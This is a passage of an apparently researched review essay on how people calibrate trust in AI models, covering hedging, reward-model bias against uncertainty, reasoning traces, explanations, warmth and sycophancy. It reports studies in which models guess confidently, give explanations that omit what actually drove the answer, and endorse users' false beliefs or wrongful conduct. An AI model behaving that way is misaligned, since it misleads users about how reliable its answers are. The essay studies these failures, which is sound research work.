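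Whether 66% reliance is too much, as the title's "overrely" implies, depends on the model and on how serious an error would be. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so someone who found looking up trivia a nuisance could reasonably have accepted all of them. The smaller Llama model's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong 70% of the time, and relying on 79% of those would be a serious mistake. Participants saw only the phrases, so they could not have adjusted their reliance to suit both models.

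Models rarely express confidence unless prompted to. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain statements such as "The answer is..." even more than on strongly worded ones. Users seem to take the absence of a hedge as a sign that nothing is wrong, much as the crew of the Royal Majesty took the receiver's silence. Leaving out "I am not sure" may therefore do more harm than adding "I am certain" to an answer.

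### Why models may hedge too little

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time. It hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

A common explanation is that developers train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the language model will learn to sound confident, even though nobody asked it to. *The Polite Liar* (2025) states this as fact, while Steyvers and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

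*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined data sets of human preferences and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Language models at the time seldom hedged, and when the researchers prompted them to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the second step on five reward models, most of them among the best publicly available. A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. The hedge was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

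All five models gave direct wrong answers higher scores than hedged wrong ones. When the researchers added the hedge only to the right answer, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. So they sometimes scored a wrong answer above the right one only because it sounded more certain.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal representation that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The reward model then still preferred the direct versions on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but preferred the hedged versions where it had ranked them wrongly. The bias had apparently obscured useful information about which answers were doubtful.

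These results make the explanation more credible, but they don't show how much RLHF contributes to the wording of today's commercial chatbots. The reward models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not use them to train a language model and see whether it stopped hedging. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matched their success rates better than earlier models' did, so calibration can improve despite preference training, if developers still use it in this form.

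Besides preferences, another possible cause is the way answers are scored in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training in which a program gives 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the model learns to guess. If a wrong answer scored -3 and "I don't know" still scored 0, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. It is hard to know how far this applies to the leading reasoning models, because their developers have not documented their reward functions.

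Steyvers and colleagues suggest another cause, unrelated to rewards. A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each to fit the text so far. Once it has given an answer, it may go on to write an explanation that supports it, even if it had assigned another answer almost the same probability.

Developers may also have a commercial reason to discourage hedging. In the trivia game, 74% of players were willing to work with the confident agent again, but only 40% with the unsure one.

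### Ambiguous, constant and human-like hedges

Even if developers remove these pressures, people will still interpret the same hedge very differently. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which "possible" stood for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A model that used the word only for answers that are right 42% of the time would be well calibrated by the average interpretation, but one reader could still take it to mean 17% and another 89%.

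Context also affects how people interpret probability words. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. This makes sense with a doctor, who may soften bad news out of kindness, but a chatbot may hedge for other reasons. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user's words were anxious. Users may therefore get less help with probabilities when they need it most.

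Percentages would remove the ambiguity of words, but they would help only if they reflected accuracy. A 2023 study that *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also cites found that models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Two years later, Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Some of the models used strong and weak phrases almost perfectly, while others used strong phrases more often when they were wrong.

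Hedging can also be so frequent that it is uninformative. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If it hedges on 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, then its hedged and unhedged answers are both right 80% of the time, and the hedge works like a general disclaimer. If it hedges on 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, 90% of its unhedged answers are right but only 40% of its hedged ones. Training a model simply to hedge more could move it towards the first case, so the aim has to be hedging on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

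Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate some of the ways people express uncertainty, because users understand them intuitively. This could backfire, since human-like uncertainty may itself raise trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. Ulmer and colleagues also review research on trust between people, which suggests that a confident speaker loses credibility when proved wrong, while trust in someone who hedged is more resilient.

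This need not conflict with Kim's result, because a hedge can lower confidence in one answer while raising trust in the system that gave it. A user who sees a chatbot hedge occasionally may conclude that she can believe its unhedged answers. She would be right if the hedges fell mostly on wrong answers, but random hedges would make her trust the unhedged answers more without making them more accurate. An experiment could distinguish these cases by comparing hedges that track errors with equally frequent hedges that don't, as Carter and colleagues did with SAM's tone of voice.

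## Explanations a machine gives of itself

A hedge can warn a user that an answer is doubtful, but it doesn't give her anything to examine. An explanation does, because it describes how the machine works or why its answer is right. It appeals to the basis of trust that Lee and See call process. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) describe a common theory that people trust a robot more accurately if they understand more accurately how it makes decisions. They also mention studies in which hand-written explanations helped maintain trust in an imperfect system. Those findings don't establish the theory, since the trust they maintained may be too high.

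### Knowing why an aid errs

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve the extra trust.

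Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can correct the overreaction of a user who expects machines to be nearly perfect. But the explanation doesn't change the error rate of an aid that is wrong on 40% of slides.

To calibrate her trust, a user who knows why an aid makes errors also needs to know when they will occur, as the air traffic controllers in Masalonis's study did. Learning that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers lets her discount its detections on slides with deep shadows, but only if she can see which slides those are.

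### A display and an account

On the Royal Majesty, the letters "DR" appeared because the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning. A language model's explanation has no such fixed link to the model's operation. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model writes more text, which may not describe what produced the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that the explanations models usually give are arguments that the answer is correct, and don't necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it.

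Reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps before answering, are a less clear case. The model uses these steps, called a reasoning trace, when it writes the answer, so they are part of how the answer is produced. But the trace may not mention what decided the answer, and users often don't see the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead.

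People are poor judges of which explanations reflect how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge a model's answers to exam problems, showing some the model's own trace and others an explanation that a different model had written afterwards. Participants said 83% of the time that the other model's explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the real trace. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that people understood summaries and after-the-fact explanations better than raw traces.

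A machine's explanation of itself can be persuasive for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that people prefer detailed explanations and that developers often train models on people's preferences. Readers who don't study an explanation closely may judge it by its fluency, or trust a system more simply because it gives reasons. Palod and colleagues suspect that reasoning traces persuade because they resemble the steps a human expert would write down.

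### What stated reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. They can test this by adding a misleading hint to a question and looking at the cases where the hint swayed the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from reasoning models released for anyone to run. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. A user who read only the answers would therefore have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases, compared with about 12% for a user who read only the traces.

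The second figure may make the traces look more faithful than they are, because the study searched for keywords related to the hint, and a trace can mention a hint without stating that the hint determined the answer. Results also depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured faithfulness in two ways and got 69.7% and 82.6%.

The models in these tests had followed a planted hint, so the figures don't show how often models omit an influence in ordinary use. But users give hints too, and someone who mentions what she thinks the answer is may get that answer back with an argument that never refers to her remark.

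If a model takes an answer from a hint and then writes a valid proof without mentioning the hint, the proof is still sound. A user who can follow the proof doesn't need it to be faithful to how the model got the answer. The omission matters more when users can't follow the proof and take its orderly steps as evidence that the model worked the answer out.

### Help from an explanation that may be wrong

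In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on people checking facts. Eighty participants, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading. Some participants saw only the claims, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict. The table shows how often participants were right when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

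| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, so the explanations seemed to save time without reducing accuracy. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so these participants would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

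Whether explanations or passages are better depends on how often the model is wrong. If people always reacted as they did in this experiment, explanations would work better once the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Current models are more accurate than GPT-3.5, so explanations have the advantage on average. The remaining errors would still mislead about two readers in three, and perhaps more if readers got used to finding no errors.

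Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, and they made 30% of the details wrong. Each participant could consult the full article, three passages from it, or a language model's explanation. The percentages in the table are calculated from each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answers.

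| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The groups' overall accuracy ranged only from 81% to 86%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The averages alone would not have shown that people given explanations missed most of the errors.

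Participants who read explanations did not trust them more than other participants trusted the article or the passages. But the explanations raised trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, even though its accuracy was the same for everyone. Those who read explanations rated their trust in the AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the article and 4.3 for those with passages.

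The instructions may have contributed to this. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The researchers had actually asked that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. People who thought they were reading an independent check had good reason to accept it. The result is therefore better evidence of how users respond to a one-sided explanation they mistake for an independent check than of how they would respond to one they knew was one-sided.

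### Showing the steps

Visible reasoning might help more than a finished argument, because users can see where a model expresses doubt or revises its answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high school graduates, who knew some science but probably could not solve problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

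| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces made people accept more answers whether they were right or wrong, and only the two-sided explanation helped people tell the difference. But in the paper's own figures, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. People who saw summaries accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Of the four kinds of explanation, only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers.

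None of these comparisons is very precise. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points between two groups. Si and colleagues also found that arguments on both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong verdict, but overall their participants did no better with these arguments than with the Wikipedia passages.

In Palod's data, people accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. The percentages in the paper imply that the answer was wrong in about 45% of the first group of cases and 56% of the second, so people treated a helpful-looking trace as much stronger evidence of a right answer than it was. However, they rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

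#### Reasoning against what the user already knows

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning would make people neglect something important they already knew about how it works. In their experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and predicted whether candidates would be hired, first on their own and then with an AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

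Participants agreed with the AI on 77.3% of these later candidates when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy in every group, by 18.2 percentage points with no reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning, and 15.0 with long reasoning. Part of this difference arose because visible reasoning had already slightly improved people's accuracy on the earlier candidates, when the AI knew as much as they did, so they had less left to gain.

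Four points of extra agreement is a modest effect. People agreed with the AI less once they knew what it lacked, but the drop was smaller when they could read its reasoning. The length of the reasoning made no difference, unlike in Steyvers's experiment, where longer explanations raised people's estimates of a model's accuracy.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people use GPT-4o's predictions to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Prose explanations led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often and did not make their judgments more accurate, even though they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

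### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources can have a different effect, because they lead to evidence outside the explanation. Kim and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from a fictional language model. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without links. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

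People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are useful because readers can notice them without knowing the subject. In one of Si's examples, ChatGPT's argument against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that Neptune has 14. But only three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contained contradictions. These arose naturally rather than being added for the experiment, so something else about those three questions might have made people doubtful.

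A link helps most if someone opens it and the page is relevant to the claim. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links. For users who don't open them, links only change how the answer looks, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer poorly.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

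*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier experiments found no such reduction because they tested the wrong kind of explanation. In its account, people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task. They can accept the machine's answer, do the task themselves, or verify the answer, perhaps using the explanation. Overreliance should fall if the explanation makes verifying easier, but not if verifying takes as much effort as it would without the explanation, because people then have no new reason to verify.

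In simple terms, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is what an error would cost, and c is the cost of a check that would catch it. The earlier professional, whose machine is wrong 10% of the time, can expect to lose 6 minutes per unchecked answer if an error costs her 60, so a 15-minute check isn't worth it. An explanation that repeats the answer at greater length leaves the check at 15 minutes. One that points to the right paragraph of a document might cut it to 2 minutes, and then she should check.

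This argument accounts for explanations that have no effect, but not for Si, Irons and Kim's finding that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. One possible reason is that an explanation also changes the user's estimate of p, the chance of an error. If a fluent argument convinces her that p is only 2%, she expects to lose just 1.2 minutes by not checking, so even a 2-minute check seems a waste of time. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance if it mainly makes checking quicker, or increase it if it mainly makes checking seem unnecessary.

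In several of the experiments, only the second effect had much chance to occur. Irons's participants in the explanation group could not open the article. Palod's participants could see the whole exam problem but mostly lacked the knowledge to test the steps. Marusich's had the same facts as the AI, but checking those facts could not settle whether a particular student had passed. Kim's participants, by contrast, could click on a source.

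*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is consistent with this view. It compared visual pattern puzzles with logic problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. On the puzzles, a language model's explanations did not improve accuracy over its answer alone. On the logic problems, they gave the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of explanations by experts. Perhaps readers could compare each step of a verbal argument with the text of the problem, while a description of shapes was harder to match to a picture. The two tasks differ in other ways, so a better test would use one task and vary only how easily people could check the explanation.

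Making evidence easier to reach may not be enough if people have no time to use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked the claims in a model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Several made few edits to the model's answers because they were short of time.

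## Warmth, agreement and supposed intentions

Explanations concern how a machine works, but a conversational system can also seem to have good intentions toward its user. These apparent intentions relate to purpose, another of Lee and See's bases of trust. The pump controller's purpose was what its designers had built it to do, and operators read about it in a manual. A chatbot that writes "I'm here for you" encourages users to judge its benevolence, as they would a friend's or mentor's.

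Warm phrasing is poor evidence of benevolence, because developers train models to write this way. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users, and that Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance. A warm reply therefore reveals that its maker's purpose included warm replies, but not whether the maker wanted them because they help people, because they keep people coming back, or both.

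Researchers who study trust between colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on evidence that someone is able and reliable, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond and a sense that the other person cares. Daniel McAllister drew this distinction for managers in 1995. A patient who thinks her surgeon is excellent but cold has a lot of cognitive trust and little affective trust. Researchers can check cognitive trust in a machine against how often the machine is right. It is much less clear what would make affective trust in a machine too high or too low, but affective trust matters for calibration if people who feel cared for follow more advice.

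### Varying warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied these impressions separately. Each of 115 participants had 18 exchanges with a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0, more than 2,000 in all, on one topic: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

For 58 participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, the instructions varied two kinds of empathy in the same way. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings rose from the minimal to the maximal setting.

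| What the researchers raised | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.3 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | 0.5 |

Competence affected trust in the chatbot almost four times as much as warmth did, and nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came from raising it from the minimal to the medium setting. Warmth was the main reason the chatbot seemed human. People found a chatbot that seemed to share their feelings more human but no more trustworthy.

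This is fairly reassuring for calibration, since trust ought to follow competence. But the effect sizes depend on how far apart the settings were, and a chatbot told to be minimally competent may be far worse than anything people normally use. If real products differ little in competence and a lot in warmth, warmth could account for more of the differences in trust between them.

Raising the chatbot's warmth also increased its perceived competence by 0.4 points, and raising its competence increased its perceived warmth by 0.9. Warmth may therefore have increased trust partly by making the chatbot's answers seem better. Kadambi and colleagues measured only ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would have followed a warm chatbot's advice more often.

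People found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed relationships or lifestyle, but they didn't trust it significantly more, even though one might expect benevolence to matter more for relationship advice than for biology. This comparison is less precise than the others because each participant discussed only one topic.

### Attributed intelligence and attributed feelings

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured whether people took advice. In July and August 2024, they asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering, participants saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken an earlier version of the test. Either before or after the task, participants also rated how capable ChatGPT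 was of 20 mental states.

Participants gave ChatGPT an average rating of 59 out of 100 for states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, but only 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness and fear. Those who attributed more intelligence to it took its advice more often. In the study's regression, an intelligence rating 25 points higher corresponded to switching answers in at least 8 more of every 100 cases in which ChatGPT disagreed with the participant. Those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often.

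People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT tended to say they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they tended to take very slightly less of its advice (−0.10). A survey alone would therefore have suggested that they relied on it more. Similarly, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice.

These are correlations, so they don't show that attributing intelligence to a model makes people take its advice. People who have found ChatGPT useful may both call it intelligent and listen to it. The study also used a factual task, and Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health.

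The experiment also could not show whose trust was better calibrated. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. With only two possible answers, exactly one is right whenever participant and advice disagree, and because the two were about equally accurate overall, each was right in about half of those cases. Participants switched in 58% of them and ended up 63.1% accurate, almost the same as before. Those who saw ChatGPT as intelligent and deferred to it lost no accuracy on average, but only because the advice happened to be about as accurate as their own first answers.

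### Training a model to be warm

The experiments on manners and voice described earlier tried to change a machine's manner without changing its accuracy, but training can change both at once. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on five models, including GPT-4o.

The researchers took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite each ChatGPT reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation but the same content. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

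The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warm training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions. The increase also depended on what else the user wrote.

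| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for, or deference to, the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A user might express a false belief by writing, "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models also made more errors when users added false beliefs, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with them. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery and undue approval of what users do.

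Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the models made roughly as many errors as before, or fewer. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the difference. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the common human habit of softening or withholding the truth to keep a relationship pleasant. Because of this habit, warm language may tend to accompany agreement in human writing. Warm rewriting could then strengthen both warmth and agreement, even when each rewritten reply is accurate. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with their originals, so it is not certain that every reply was accurate.

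The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could therefore miss the change. A user could also miss it if she tried a warm model with a few neutral questions and later asked it something while upset and mistaken. Her trust would need an unusual kind of specificity, varying with her own state as well as with the subject.

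No users interacted with the warm models in this study, so it shows that the models deserved less trust, but not whether people would trust them more. If Kadambi's results carry over, warmth would make a model less reliable while increasing users' trust in it. Suppose a user correctly expects a model to be wrong 20% of the time. Warm training raises its error rate to 27%, while its friendlier tone leads her to expect 15%. She now underestimates its error rate by 12 percentage points, of which 7 come from the model's extra errors and only 5 from her own misjudgement.

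The size of the effect in current commercial chatbots is uncertain. The version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024, and large developers may use more elaborate training that rewards accuracy as well as warmth. The cold-trained models show that a change of style need not reduce accuracy. But many companion apps probably rely on simple training like the study's.

### What agreement is worth

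A user who knows little about a subject may judge a chatbot partly by whether it agrees with what she already thinks. This is reasonable to a point, since she is often right, but it favours a chatbot that agrees too readily.

Suppose a user asks two assistants about the same 100 beliefs she holds, 70 of which are true. Both assistants confirm all 70 true beliefs. The first also confirms 6 of the 30 false ones, and the second confirms 18.

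| | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs it confirms | 76 | 88 |
| False beliefs it corrects | 24 | 12 |
| Chance that a confirmed belief is true | 92% | 80% |

A user who counts agreement as success will prefer the second assistant, even though it corrects half as many of her mistakes and its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right. If it agreed with everything, its agreement would be no evidence at all. The more often a user is wrong, the more this way of counting misleads her, so it is least reliable for the people who most need correcting.

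Trust is especially hard to calibrate when the advice concerns personal conflicts, because there is no definitive answer to check it against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of posts to a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

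In their live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the model treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined they had written one of four such Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved of the behaviour described or criticized it.

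People who received approval became more convinced that they were in the right. Their ratings were 25% higher than the other group's in the live experiment, and 43% and 62% higher in the other two experiments. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends.

Participants also trusted the approving model more. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title separates performance trust (confidence that the model is capable and reliable) from moral trust (the belief that it has qualities such as integrity and truthfulness). These are close to cognitive and affective trust, though believing that someone has integrity differs from feeling a bond with them. In the live experiment, participants rated the approving model 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

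The live experiment compared the approving model with one instructed to disapprove, not with an impartial one. Some of the difference may therefore reflect annoyance at criticism rather than pleasure at agreement. However, this design makes the experiment a good test of calibration. Both models' verdicts were set before the participant typed anything, so neither was evidence of who was right, and a well-calibrated user would have trusted the two models equally. Participants described the two as objective or fair about equally often, so they apparently did not notice the approving model's bias.

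In the imagined conflicts, people arguably should have trusted the critical reply more, because it matched the community's judgement. That judgement was only one forum's opinion, but it was independent of the person asking.

### When agreement lowers trust

Other experiments found that sycophancy can reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model. For one group, the model agreed with their apparent beliefs about facts, even when those beliefs were false. These participants relied on it 58% of the time, and their reported trust fell from before the task to after it, while the other group's rose.

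The results likely differ from Cheng's because factual errors are easier to catch. People who know the right answer or can look it up will notice when a model endorses a wrong one, but they can't look up who was at fault in a quarrel with a roommate. Even the lower reliance rate of 58% may have been overreliance, since the model deliberately repeated people's mistakes.

Agreement may also look insincere when flattery comes with it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), 224 people used a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its position to theirs or kept its own. Adapting lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when neutral. People's ratings of how authentic the chatbot seemed followed the same pattern.

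The preprint by Cheng and colleagues contains a similar result that gets less attention. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, some replies also sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. Approval raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the replies were machine-like, but the paper's coefficients imply that it made almost no difference when they were friendly. The friendly style made critical replies seem more principled but had no such effect on approving ones, perhaps because people expect a friend to take their side.

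Yet the friendly approving replies convinced people just as effectively that they had been right. A user can therefore doubt a flatterer's integrity and still think better of herself afterwards. If so, making sycophancy more obvious would bring trust closer to how trustworthy the machine is, but would not undo all the harm.

People do not always want a machine to sound human. In *HumT DumT*, Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky (2025) devised a measure of human-like tone and a separate one of social perceptions, which Ibrahim's team later used to score warmth. They applied the tone measure to model outputs that people had compared, and found that in many contexts people preferred the less human-like ones. This counts against the idea that users always reward warmth, though preferring an answer is not the same as trusting it.

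Some of this variation may depend on what people are using the machine for. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust eight aspects of a chatbot's personality, including decency and subservience, as they talked to it. Their choices depended on whether they were seeking information, emotional support or help in evaluating a situation, and they reported greater trust. That extra trust is hard to justify if it comes from the chatbot's manner, because a user can't judge whether the answers are right from a manner she set herself.

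### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the trade-offs they found in the laboratory also arise in real products.

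The incident fits both sets of experiments. If users rate agreeable answers more highly in the moment, as Cheng's participants did, a developer who trains a model on those ratings will make it more agreeable without meaning to. Once the agreement became blatant, users complained, much as Sun's participants lost trust in the chatbot that both flattered and adapted.

Public complaints are a crude check, however, because they come from people who have noticed the problem. The approving replies in Cheng's imagined conflicts came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released before the update. Each sided with a person the Reddit community had condemned, and readers trusted these replies more than critical ones. Withdrawing the update removed an unusually obvious form of sycophancy, but a less obvious form predated the update.

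Developers have since tried to reduce sycophancy. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues report that OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5 list a reduction among the model's improvements. But GPT-5 was one of the 11 models in Cheng's preprint, which found high rates of endorsement overall.

### Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Some philosophers would object to most of this vocabulary because they think machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can trust. The objection draws on Annette Baier's distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between relying on someone, which means counting on how they will behave, and trusting them, which means depending on their goodwill. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept late one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he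 had never taken responsibility for their timekeeping.

By this test, the officers of the Royal Majesty relied on their GPS receiver but did not trust it, because it could fail but could not betray them.

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies the distinction to artificial intelligence by considering three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to act from goodwill, and the normative account requires it to be answerable for what it does. Ryan argues that AI satisfies neither, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. It does satisfy the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction from evidence, but Ryan regards that as reliance rather than trust. He also warns that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

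This disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. Lee and See's definition doesn't require goodwill, so an operator can trust a pump in their sense. Someone who accepts Ryan's argument could replace "trust" with "expected reliability" in most of the experiments on pumps, alarms and cockpit aids without changing the findings.

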